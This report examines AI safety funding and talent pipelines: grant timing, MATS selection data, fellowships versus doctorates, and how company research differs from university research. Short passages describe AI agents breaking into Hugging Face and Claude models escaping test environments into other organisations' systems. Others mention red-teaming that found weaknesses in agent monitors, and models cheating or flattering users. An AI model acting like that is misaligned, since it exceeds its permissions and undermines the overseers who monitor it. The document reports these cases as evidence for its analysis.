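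Several funders can also lose their money at the same time, because much of it depends on the value of AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection covers all causes and assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. Anthropic had done so by late November, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026). Stan points out that future checks on AI companies may therefore depend on the companies' own share prices. Redwood, for example, was one of the two outside groups OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

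Chen asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years. The OpenAI Foundation's stake, worth about $130 billion in March, would shrink to $26 billion, barely more than the foundation has already pledged. Tallinn is also exposed, as one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Tuna and Moskovitz had less directly at stake. Their Anthropic holding was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, about 2 per cent of their fortune and foundation combined, and they had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Chen still suspects that Moskovitz is heavily exposed to AI.

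Nobody knows how likely such a crash is. One commenter on Chen's questions said that Claude put it at 10 per cent, but the commenter would have guessed higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding is less valuable if AI stalls. That is reasonable if slower AI progress caused the crash, but not if one company collapses for its own reasons while its competitors carry on. The 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded safety research, showed that a donor can disappear while AI progress continues.

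### The length and speed of grants

A short grant leaves a researcher little time to get results before asking for more money. Suppose a grant lasts one year and the funder takes six months to decide on a renewal. To avoid a gap in pay, the researcher has to apply after six months. If the funder decides in eight weeks, the researcher can wait about ten months. With a three-year grant, the researcher has two and a half years to get results, even if the decision takes six months.

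Decision times vary widely. Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several donors consider the same applications, claims that charities wait more than six months on average for a decision. It has an interest in making the alternatives look slow, but SFF's timetable is similar. The main SFF deadline in 2026 was 22 April, with recommendations planned for between September and November. SFF also makes faster grants, typically of up to $400,000. Astralis Foundation promised a final decision within eight weeks for *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals it ran with Macroscopic. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after first speaking with its founder, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman.

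Some of the delay comes from funders waiting for each other. An early investor in a company gets more shares for the money, but an early donor gets nothing extra, and a donor who waits may find that someone else has paid. Lightcone Commons tries to remove this reason to wait by splitting each project's cost among the donors who want to fund it, in proportion to their total giving in that round. If one donor gives $9 million in total, another gives $1 million, and both want to fund a $100,000 project, they pay $90,000 and $10,000. The platform and its evaluators take 5 per cent between them.

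Faster grant decisions leave less time to check applications. A typical grant from Coefficient Giving now needs the active approval of only one person besides the investigator. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has recommended grants for SFF three times, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that he spent well over the required hours in 2024 and 2025 but still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied on rules of thumb. Such shortcuts may be sensible for a $20,000 grant, where a mistake costs less than a long investigation, but they are much riskier for a $20 million grant.

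Grant length may also affect how ambitious the research is, since longer grants would give researchers more freedom to attempt hard problems, but also more time to continue with a bad idea. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complains that incentives in jobs and funding discourage ambitious safety research, and he thanks people who took risks on projects that didn't work out. A commenter called Buck was glad that the Alignment Research Center had tried its approach, but he thought interpretability had probably been bad for the field overall because its researchers could have done something more useful. This disagreement concerns a great deal of work, as interpretability is the largest subject in the conference count.

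Grants may be too short or take too long to award if researchers leave between grants, spend months on applications, or only do projects that end just before the renewal date. But a funder that decides quickly may not have checked what the last grant achieved.

### Who chooses the topic?

Funders shape research most directly when they announce what they will pay for. The Astralis Foundation set aside about $10 million for work on what countries other than the United States and China can do about AI. According to Shapira, Tallinn's priorities include speed limits on training runs, certificates for large data centres and a global off switch. Thinking Machines Lab wants research on models whose weights anyone can download, which is the kind it releases. A researcher who wants to slow down the training of new models would do better to apply to Astralis or Tallinn than to a company that trains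 them, though a proposal to Astralis would have to address the role of countries other than the United States and China.

The best-known estimate of how much it costs to make scientists change topic comes from Kyle Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020). It used data on targeted funding from the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research. Myers found that scientists will change direction for money, but that even a small change takes a substantial amount. He also found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the cost.

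This finding applies only partly to AI safety. A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment, new samples and years to learn the new field, but a machine-learning researcher who moves from making models more capable to making them safer can keep the same code, computers and often the same models. The 804 safety papers in 2026 with no detected link to a safety organisation suggest that many researchers have moved without much help from safety funders, though some may have changed little besides the wording of their abstracts. Unlike most biologists, machine-learning researchers can also take a very well-paid job at an AI company, which makes a modest grant less tempting.

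An example from outside AI is consistent with Myers. Balsa Research, which campaigns against an American shipping law called the Jones Act, gave about $60,000 in total to two academic teams and has seen no meaningful results. Balsa explains in its fundraising letter, published in Zvi's *Giving Tuesday* (2026), that economics students at leading universities have so many options that one more source of funding barely affects them. Two teams and a small sum are very weak evidence, but the explanation would apply at least as well to machine learning.

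Tsimerman's institute is a much more expensive attempt. It aims to bring 10 to 30 mathematicians to the San Francisco Bay Area by January, and 30 to 100 by September 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. Its initial $10 million is $330,000 to $1 million for each mathematician in the first group. That is enough to offer people a new job, whereas most research grants only lead them to adjust the one they have. The money will have a lasting effect on what the mathematicians study if they keep working on safety after the first grants run out, rather than returning to their old subjects.

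Companies that fund outside research raise a further worry, because the results may embarrass them. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI says its money does not influence which projects the Alignment Project selects. The British institute runs the selection, which gives some protection, but it can't stop applicants from choosing a topic less likely to embarrass a funder before they apply. If a fund supported 60 projects and none of them could produce a finding that its corporate backers would dislike, one should ask whether anyone had proposed such a project.

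### When pay absorbs the money

Extra money can raise salaries without producing much more research. Most research spending goes on pay, and a country can't quickly train many more scientists. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that when the American government spent more, a significant part of the increase therefore went into higher wages for existing scientists. Goolsbee estimated that ignoring this effect could make research spending look 30 to 50 per cent more effective than it was.

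The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of supply, ε, which is the percentage rise in the number of researchers when pay rises by 1 per cent. Spending on pay equals the number of researchers multiplied by average pay. For small changes, this gives:

growth in researchers ≈ ε / (1 + ε) × growth in spending

With ε = 1, a 10 per cent rise in spending produces 5 per cent more researchers and 5 per cent higher pay. With ε = 4, it produces 8 per cent more researchers and 2 per cent higher pay. With ε = 0.25, it produces 2 per cent more researchers and 8 per cent higher pay.

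For AI safety, ε probably differs a lot between jobs. Safety nonprofits employ a small share of the world's machine-learning researchers, so they can hire many more beginners without raising pay much. The problem is therefore milder than the one Goolsbee studied, where the government was a huge buyer. Experienced people who can lead a project are much scarcer. If two safety groups compete for the same research director, one pays more to hire that person and the other still has a job to fill.

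Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to consider higher salaries and more computing power so that they can compete for talent. A raise that keeps a good researcher from leaving for a company that builds more capable models may be worth a lot, even though the headcount stays the same. When a group hires, the benefit to the field depends on where the new staff come from. If a group's staff budget doubles from $10 million to $20 million while the cost of each researcher rises from $200,000 to $260,000, it can employ about 77 people instead of 50, a rise of 54 per cent. Safety research gains 27 researchers if the new staff all come from outside the field, but it may gain none if they come from other safety nonprofits.

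### Is the field short of money, people or projects?

AI safety funders disagree about what the field lacks. The best evidence that it lacks money comes from funders who turn good applicants away. In 2021 Zvi struggled to find applications to SFF that deserved funding. By 2024 there were plenty, and in 2025 there were even more, many from organisations that had outgrown what the fund could support. His standards may have changed in those years, but such a shift within a single fund is still meaningful evidence of a shortage. Coefficient Giving also expects to keep refusing some good proposals, even with a billion dollars to commit, because it wants to concentrate on its most important bets.

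Coefficient Giving thinks the main shortage is of people. "There are more promising projects than there are people to work on them," it wrote in its announcement. Its own work is also limited more by staff time than by money. Its view is strong evidence about the large organisations it funds, because a funder with money to spend has little reason to invent a shortage of recipients, but weaker evidence about people it never meets, such as a student in Beijing or a first-time applicant to the Long-Term Future Fund.

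Others think the field most needs new projects and people willing to lead them. Coefficient Giving partly agrees, since its Project Tailwind offers founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. Astral Codex Ten, which publicised the offer, says billionaires already cover most of the obvious needs, with exceptions such as political candidates who can't accept certain institutional money. If that is right, giving more to a well-funded group will achieve much less than starting a new group that does something nobody else does. But an offer of $20 million also attracts people who are better at writing proposals than at running organisations.

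Each view can be tested. If money is scarce, funders will reject proposals that they rate above their own standard. If people are scarce, groups with money will struggle for months to fill jobs. If projects are scarce, money will go unspent while capable people are without work. The second test is harder to interpret, because a job that nobody suitable will take for $150,000 may fill quickly at $400,000. The apparent shortage of people is then partly a shortage of money, and paying the higher salary brings back the problem that Goolsbee described.

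The evidence suggests that established technical groups in the United States and Britain now lack experienced people more than money. Independent groups in China are short of money. Individuals who need $20,000 to try research for the first time may be too, because in 2026 the fund best known for such grants was making them late. A billion dollars at Coefficient Giving helps these applicants only if someone there, or at a smaller fund it supports, has time to read their applications.

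## How researchers are trained, chosen and kept

Safety organisations prefer to hire people who have already done safety research, so newcomers look for ways to get that experience first. Introductory courses explain the problem, skills courses teach them to run experiments, and fellowships pay them to do research under a mentor for a few months. Some people also do a doctorate before or after these programmes. Thousands of people now finish the programmes every year, but few employers have anyone free to supervise a beginner.

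### From a first course to a first job

BlueDot Impact runs the best-known introductory courses. Its 2022 course on alignment accepted 342 of 450 applicants and cost £440 per student. Two years later the organisers found 123 of the participants working more or less full-time on AI safety, up from 18 at the start, an increase of 105 at about £1,400 each. But the organisers judged that only about 20 of the 105 would have done something else without the course, which raises the cost to about £7,500 for each person it brought into the field. The others already wanted to work on AI safety, though the course may have got them there sooner.

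Skills courses are smaller. ARENA teaches about 30 people at a time to build and test machine-learning models. Other beginners learn by doing a project. SPAR, which is remote, part-time and unpaid, accepted about 300 people in one recent round, and AI Safety Camp puts people into small teams for a few weeks. Holton and Yagudin, in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of participants became safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher. The assessment isn't fully independent, because the camp's organisers commissioned it and the directors of the firm that produced it are alumni.

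Fellowships are full-time and paid. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people per cohort and MATS about 120, and Anthropic runs its own programme. Few people take all these steps in order before applying for a job. Among 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 12 per cent had done another fellowship first, and 11 per cent did another afterwards.

### How MATS chooses its fellows

For summer 2026, MATS offered 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or online, with a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals, travel and a research manager to keep the project on course. About 75 per cent of fellows go on to a funded extension of six to 12 months. In the autumn MATS added a third yearly cohort, cut the programme to 10 weeks and changed the terms to $5,000 a month for living costs, slightly less than the summer rate, and $8,000 a month for computing, nearly double the summer rate.

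MATS has become much harder to get into. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run it, gave the acceptance rate as 33 per cent in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, in the discussion below his essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). The 2025 figure counts everyone who began an application. Among people who completed every stage, the rate was about 7 per cent. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives a rate of 5.7 per cent for summer 2026, but MATS had changed the process by then, so the rise from 4.3 per cent may only reflect a different way of counting.

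| Stage, summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Went on to mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a work test, interview or ranking from a mentor | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The first screen used a language model to remove people who clearly fell short. In the second stage a language model scored each application against a rubric. For experimental research, the largest track, the formula was

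score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine-learning engineering made up half of the technical score, software engineering 30 per cent and mathematics 20 per cent. MATS also multiplied the research score by 1, 0.85 or 0.6, depending on how close the applicant's experience was to the mentors' subjects. If scores are out of ten, a researcher from a distant field with an 8 for research would drop to 4.8 and lose 1.6 points from the total. MATS says it wants people whom other programmes overlook, but this rule lowers the scores of some of them.

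In the third stage, applicants chose particular mentors, who tested, interviewed and ranked them. MATS then used a measure called AUC to check how well its score had predicted which applicants mentors would rank. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one, so guessing gives 0.5. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports an AUC of 0.82 for all experimental applicants but only 0.68 for those who reached the mentors. The first figure is inflated because it includes applicants whom the score had already eliminated, and mentors could hardly have ranked them.

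Predicting mentors' choices is also easier than predicting good research. Among 87 applicants who took a work test designed by Anthropic, the correlation between the score and the test result was 0.05, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.17 to 0.26. All 87 had already done well in the selection, which makes any correlation harder to see. In three earlier cohorts, results on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the fellows, according to MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*. The applications as a whole explained 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in those ratings.

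### A fellowship or a doctorate?

An American doctorate in computer science usually takes five or six years, so someone who started this autumn will probably finish in 2031 or 2032. A MATS fellowship with the longest extension takes about 15 months. For anyone who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years, this difference in length probably matters more than any other difference between the two.

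The fellowship costs less in total than a doctorate, but more per month. A summer fellow's stipend and computing came to $27,000, or about $9,700 a month, not counting housing, meals and staff. Doctoral students in the United States usually pay no fees and receive a stipend in return for research or teaching. If a student costs the university and its funders $80,000 a year, a five-year doctorate costs $400,000, or about $6,700 a month.

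MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, a ratio few university departments can match. However, the mentors are volunteers with other jobs, and most work with a fellow for less than a year and a half. Professors supervise students as part of their job, and after several years they know whether a student can work alone. Employers told MATS that three months is often too short to judge this.

Fellows usually work on a mentor's subject and need something to show a future employer by the end of the programme, which favours quick experiments. Doctoral students often start with the supervisor's subject too, but they have time to give up a bad idea and develop a better one. A doctorate is therefore better suited to slow theoretical work and more likely to produce someone who can lead a project.

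Universities don't necessarily choose people more carefully than AI safety programmes do. Reviewers in the first round for Berkeley's AI doctorate are expected to spend about 10 minutes on each application, according to *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023). Its author knew people who had given up on AI safety after programmes such as MATS rejected them. Rejection is a poor reason to leave the field when selectors know so little about the applicants.

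The share of MATS applicants educated to doctoral level rose from 20 to 28 per cent over four cohorts, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, then fell to 8 per cent in summer 2026. The education levels for that last cohort add up to only 75 per cent, so missing answers may explain much of the fall.

### Too few people to supervise

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. They came from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, funders and governments, and most worked on technical safety rather than policy. MATS chose the organisations, and Teichman reported his impressions rather than counting answers, so we can't tell how many of the 23 shared a given view. MATS also has an interest in the answers, since it asks donors to pay for training. But Teichman's main finding, that the field has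 many promising beginners and too few people to supervise them, does little to promote a programme that trains beginners.

Teichman found that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops. Organisations with money to hire therefore look for people who need almost no help. A bad choice would waste a senior researcher's time, so they rely on having worked with the candidate or on a recommendation from a colleague they trust. MATS's mentors seem to choose in the same way. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that references from safety organisations were the strongest signal of whom mentors would rank. Choosing people this way is understandable, but it makes the field harder to enter for those who don't already know anyone in it.

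There were exceptions. Some large organisations had enough supervisors but couldn't get approval for more posts. At AI companies, the people who build safety methods into products are mostly experienced engineers who already work there, because the job involves making a model safer without making it worse at anything else, and a fellowship is poor preparation for that. Interviewees also expected to want experienced people even more as AI systems took over some junior work.

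The interviewees suggested six remedies:

- Observe candidates for longer than three months, to see who can work independently.
- Run four-week work trials just for hiring, which would produce less research but let an organisation assess four to five times as many people.
- Have mentors assess every fellow on the same points, such as speed, independence and judgement about which research is worth doing.
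- Let fellows practise on large shared codebases like those at AI companies.
- Place policy fellows in congressional offices, government agencies or think tanks, where they can learn how decisions are made.
- Teach fellows more about the field as a whole, including forecasting, the economics of computing and the assumptions behind different research programmes.

The first two are compatible, because a short trial can show whether someone fits a team, while a long one shows whether they can choose their own problems. The third would be easy to introduce, though mentors who want their fellows to get jobs may be generous. All six would help employers find juniors who need less supervision, but none would directly add supervisors.

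It is also unclear how short of mentors the field is. In summer 2022 MATS accepted everyone who applied to be a mentor, but for winter 2026 it accepted 27 per cent. Kidd says strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows, so most of the applicants MATS refused may not have been good enough. MATS also takes a few mentors each round for variety. If these mentors' fellows do as well as other fellows, MATS could accept more of the applicants it now turns away.

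### Why more applicants don't produce more researchers

When supervision is the limit, the number of people a programme adds to the field each year is

new researchers = mentors × fellows per mentor × share who stay in the field

The formula leaves out the number of applicants, which matters only if there are too few good ones to fill the places. Once there are enough, more applicants give mentors a better choice, but the benefit is limited when applications reveal so little about who will do well.

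Suppose a programme has 100 mentors who each take two fellows a year, and 80 per cent of fellows stay. One in eight of those who stay becomes a mentor four years after training, and no mentor leaves. The programme then adds 160 researchers a year until the first 20 new mentors arrive in the fifth year. The table shows how many researchers it adds in a given year when one assumption changes, or two in the fourth row.

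| Assumption | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 160 | 192 | 371 |
| Twice as many applicants | 160 | 192 | 371 |
| Three fellows per mentor | 240 | 312 | 737 |
| Three fellows per mentor, but only 60% stay | 180 | 221 | 450 |
| One in four becomes a mentor | 160 | 224 | 621 |
| Fellows become mentors after two years | 160 | 262 | 577 |

Taking a third fellow looks like the best option, but most of the gain disappears if the fellows get less attention and more of them leave. Keeping people in research long enough to supervise others makes no difference for the first four years but a large difference after ten. This is a problem for people who run programmes and expect advanced AI soon, because their best way of gaining supervisors may take effect too late.

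Recruiting experienced researchers from other fields is a faster way to add places. If twenty of them were ready to mentor after a year, they would add as many places in the second year as the programme's own fellows add in the fifth. The starting case doesn't account for these recruits or for mentors who quit, so the real number of places could be higher or lower.

The field already trains more people than it seems able to employ. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites a review in which Weronika Żurek estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in 2026. If 80 per cent of them stayed in the field, they would add 1,600 to 2,000 researchers in one year, more than the 1,100 full-time equivalents that McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. Some will go to universities and other employers he didn't count, and some fellowships are part-time,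 but many of the rest probably won't find a safety job. The 80 per cent figure for MATS therefore shouldn't be applied to every fellowship.

### Would the alumni have worked on safety anyway?

MATS told applicants for summer 2026 that about 80 per cent of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10 per cent have co-founded safety start-ups. MATS didn't explain in the announcement how it arrived at these figures. Its alumni surveys are of limited help because many alumni don't answer, and one survey had a response rate of only 46 per cent. If 80 per cent of the people who answered such a survey worked on safety, the true share could be from 37 per cent, if none of the others did, to 91 per cent, if they all did.

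A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 answers, or about 28 per cent of alumni if MATS asked all 446 fellows it had trained by the end of that year. In the cohort table that MATS published, about 101 of 106 respondents worked at a safety organisation and about 86 at a leading AI company. At least 81 people must have been counted in both groups, which makes it hard to tell what kind of work they do. MATS also warns that successful alumni are more likely to reply. A quick count based on public profiles, which avoid this problem, also found roughly 80 per cent of alumni from nine fellowships in safety work, though it used no fixed definition of such work. It is therefore plausible that 80 per cent of MATS alumni end up in safety work.

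It is much harder to say how many of them are there because of MATS. In a survey from about two years ago, 78 per cent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but that figure combines two very different answers. Thomas-Walters, a professional programme evaluator who is new to AI safety, points out that 30 per cent of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen may well have entered the field without MATS. Even when a fellow gets a job because of the programme, the field gains little if the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good.

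Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into safety work sooner. Ten per cent of alumni said the programme had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent said by one to six months. Kidd also quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who said that Apollo Research, the testing organisation he leads, would not exist without MATS. One such organisation could be worth more than dozens of ordinary placements. But these are the opinions of people who liked the programme enough to answer, and they cannot know what rejected applicants did instead.

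Thomas-Walters checked 17 training programmes and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave the full cost per outcome. She proposes comparing people just above the cut-off for admission with people just below it. Selection is so imprecise near the cut-off that the two groups should be similar, so a difference in their later careers would be good evidence of the programme's effect. To show how imprecise selection can be, she cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior colleagues, in which the two who turned out best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

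MATS has the data to do this. In summer 2026 mentors ranked 189 people, of whom 126 got offers and 63 went on a waiting list. Eighteen months after the decision, someone could look up how many in each group work on safety. With shares p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is about

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

If 80 per cent of the first group and 70 per cent of the second worked on safety, the difference would be 10 percentage points with a margin of error of 13, so it could be due to chance. Combining four cohorts of this size would cut the margin of error to about 7.

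Another weakness of the comparison is that it would make MATS look less effective than it is, because some people on the waiting list will get into a later cohort or another fellowship. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26 per cent of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. The method also provides little evidence about the strongest fellows, who never came close to rejection. An organiser at ML4Good, another training programme, objected that the top three people in a cohort of 15 often matter more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to have succeeded without help. Both points are reasonable, and deciding which matters more would require data on the second group's careers.

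Other commenters wanted MATS to go further and choose at random among its best applicants. Kidd resisted because mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their own fellows, and because he thinks there is too little time before advanced AI to risk a weaker cohort. These are serious objections to a lottery, but not to looking up past applicants, which doesn't affect who gets in. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail but hadn't published the results. The funder's decision to support MATS is therefore some evidence that the programme works, but outsiders can't check the reasoning.

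### Too many researchers and too few founders?

Of the 126 people who received MATS offers for summer 2026, 107 had applied for experimental research, but only 20 for technical governance and 17 for policy and strategy. Some had applied for more than one track. Across the wider field, research fellowships train more than 2,000 people a year, while programmes for managers, organisers and other non-researchers train perhaps 300.

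In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argued that the field gives researchers more status than founders and often better pay, which draws people away from starting and running organisations. He wanted the field to grow 10- to 100-fold in eight years, or 33 to 78 per cent a year. He said the number of employed researchers was growing by only 25 per cent a year, enough for a sixfold rise over that period, while applications from would-be mentors were growing by 50 per cent a year. New organisations could employ more of these people. Kidd acknowledged that he had a conflict of interest as a founder himself, and that his claims had less support than he would like.

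A critic who hires for Lightcone Infrastructure agreed that more people should start organisations but disliked the emphasis on growth. He argued that inexperienced founders will tend to build whatever the market pays for, such as training environments that AI companies use to improve their models. He wanted founders to show first that they understand the problem, preferably by writing about it. Kidd replied that he knew of only two start-ups from the safety community selling such products, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. The critic expected many more of these start-ups, because the business had only recently become profitable.

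They also disagreed about MATS's fellows. The critic thought the fellows' quality had fallen with each recent cohort, and claimed that half of them now couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd rejected that claim and said that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all risen. The coding scores are weak support, since MATS later found that they don't predict mentors' ratings. The ratings are better evidence, but they may have risen because more mentors now want fellows who are good at experiments and care less about whether those fellows can judge which experiments matter. If so, the critic could be right that quality fell even though ratings rose.

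Teichman's interviewees mostly supported the demand for variety. Technical teams still wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing research programme, but most expected people who can start a new programme to become more valuable within two years. They also wanted more managers. Policy organisations complained that technically strong candidates often don't know which agencies exist or how laws are made, and said people learn this mainly by working in government. Teichman interviewed few policy organisations, so this part of his report is less certain.

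Training more managers wouldn't necessarily fix the shortage of supervisors. A good manager can plan a project, keep it on schedule and free a senior researcher to supervise another junior, but can't always tell whether an idea is worth pursuing. Senior researchers who give up mentoring to found organisations may even make the shortage worse at first. In summer 2026, Constellation and the training organisation Kairos started a three-month programme for 15 to 30 non-researchers, and MATS added a founding and field-building track that autumn. It is too early to tell whether graduates of either will build organisations that can take on the people the fellowships already produce.

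## Universities, companies and access to AI models

A newcomer who finishes a fellowship can study some safety questions with a downloaded model and a few rented processors. Studying others requires models or records that only an AI company has. Where researchers work therefore affects what they can find out, and company rules affect how much of it they can publish.

### What each question requires

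Researchers may need model weights, training data, computing power or permission to test. The weights are the numbers a network learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, retrain it and examine how it works inside. Without them, researchers can only send requests to a company's servers and read the answers, on the company's terms.

| Question | Who can answer it | Access needed |
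|---|---|---|
| Can a change in training stop a small model from learning to cheat? | Almost anyone | Downloadable weights and a little computing power |
| Which training runs, if any, taught OpenAI's agents the behaviour behind their attack on Hugging Face in July 2026? | OpenAI, or investigators it lets in | The models involved, their training data and complete transcripts |
| Does Anthropic's evidence support its own claims about risk? | People who don't work for Anthropic | The unredacted report, the evidence behind it and permission to publish |
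| Do chatbots make some users emotionally dependent? | Companies most easily, or outsiders with company data | Records of real conversations over months |

Wichers and colleagues answered a question of the first kind with models as small as Gemma 2B. The Hugging Face question is much harder for outsiders to answer. According to The Decoder, the model-testing group METR said a full investigation of such an incident would require running every model involved, trying to reproduce the behaviour, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff, which could take weeks or months.

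Anthropic's staff can also check the company's claims, but readers cannot know whether they have done so critically. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI systems automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed them, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

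Outsiders also find faults that insiders have missed. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. In October one person from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI for three weeks and also found new weaknesses. If a company assigned its own employees to this work, they might share the assumptions of the colleagues who built the system.

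### Computing power and people

Industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from universities, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). The computing power used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months. At that rate, it grows roughly 150-fold over a three-year grant, so a university that bought enough processors to train a leading model at the start would be far behind by the end.

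These figures overstate the problem for safety research, because few safety researchers need to train a leading model from scratch. Most need to run one, retrain it or study its internals. Public computing programmes can help them do this if the model's weights are available. The American pilot of a National AI Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, and in September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for an operations centre to prepare a permanent version. But these programmes cannot give academics information that companies keep private, such as how OpenAI trained its latest model.

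Universities have been losing people as well. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reported that almost 70 per cent of new AI doctoral graduates went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Companies pay more, have the best models and can spend more on research. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats an older comparison in which the American government gave $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. When professors of AI safety join a company, they may improve its models, but their students lose a supervisor, and the field already has too few supervisors.

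Company and university research overlap more than these comparisons suggest. Google DeepMind appears on 107 safety papers in the 2026 conference count but led only 42. On the other 65, its employees contributed to a project led by someone else, such as a university group or a MATS fellow with a mentor at DeepMind. The figure of 42 may be somewhat low, because the people who made the count credited universities and nonprofits with the lead more readily than companies. Even so, DeepMind clearly influences many papers that a reader would attribute to someone else. Some of its outside co-authors probably also get advice about large models that isn't in published papers.

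### What company papers study and leave out

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Credit for joint papers was split, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. Counted this way, the universities published 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527. Safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'.

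The companies' work was much more influential. Other researchers cited their papers 78 times on average, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. The real gap is probably larger, because the data omit the roughly 13,000 citations of a famous OpenAI alignment paper. Citations show whose questions other people take up, though not whether a result is correct. The companies' questions were mostly about alignment and testing before release, while research on bias was by then done mostly at universities.

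Strauss and colleagues' main complaint is that companies neglect what happens once people use the systems. Only 4 per cent of company papers dealt with high-risk uses and effects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. However, the figure for universities was only 6 per cent. Dividing their counts by each group's total output gives a more mixed picture:

| Subject | University papers | Per 1,000 | Company papers | Per 1,000 |
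|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 14.8 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Medicine | 53 | 14.8 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 10.1 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Hallucinations, coding and factual errors | 28 | 7.8 | 24 | 15.7 |
| Flattery, persuasion, addiction, reward hacking | 16 | 4.5 | 6 | 3.9 |
| Audits, standards, disclosure | 15 | 4.2 | 7 | 4.6 |

Companies wrote relatively little about misinformation and medicine, but they wrote about errors twice as often as universities. That fits a commercial explanation, since customers complain about errors. The rates for flattery, persuasion and addiction hardly differ between the two groups, and neither published any papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Commercial caution can't explain why universities avoided the subject, but lack of data might, because companies hold the conversation logs, incident reports and internal test results needed for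 such a study.

The method could also have missed some work. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for fixed keywords, so a paper on "emotional reliance" would not have counted unless it also used one of their terms. They could count only what companies had published. A company may have studied addiction carefully without publishing the results, which would help its own users but no one else.

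### Do companies avoid awkward findings?

The case for company research is that its researchers know how the model was made, can test changes on a real product, and work near the people who can adopt them. Anthropic, for example, quickly adopted inoculation prompting.

AI companies can lose money by publishing some of their findings. A study showing that a chatbot harms teenagers could help those teenagers sue its developer, while a study showing that a new training method makes a model cheat less helps the developer sell its product. Strauss and colleagues argue that the companies with the best data on harm therefore have the least reason to publish it.

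Companies publish some embarrassing results. Anthropic has disclosed that Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published results from tests of each other's public models. Anthropic reported some "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Companies can publish a competitor's faults more easily than their own, but Anthropic also reported that its own models, like OpenAI's, had some trouble with flattery.

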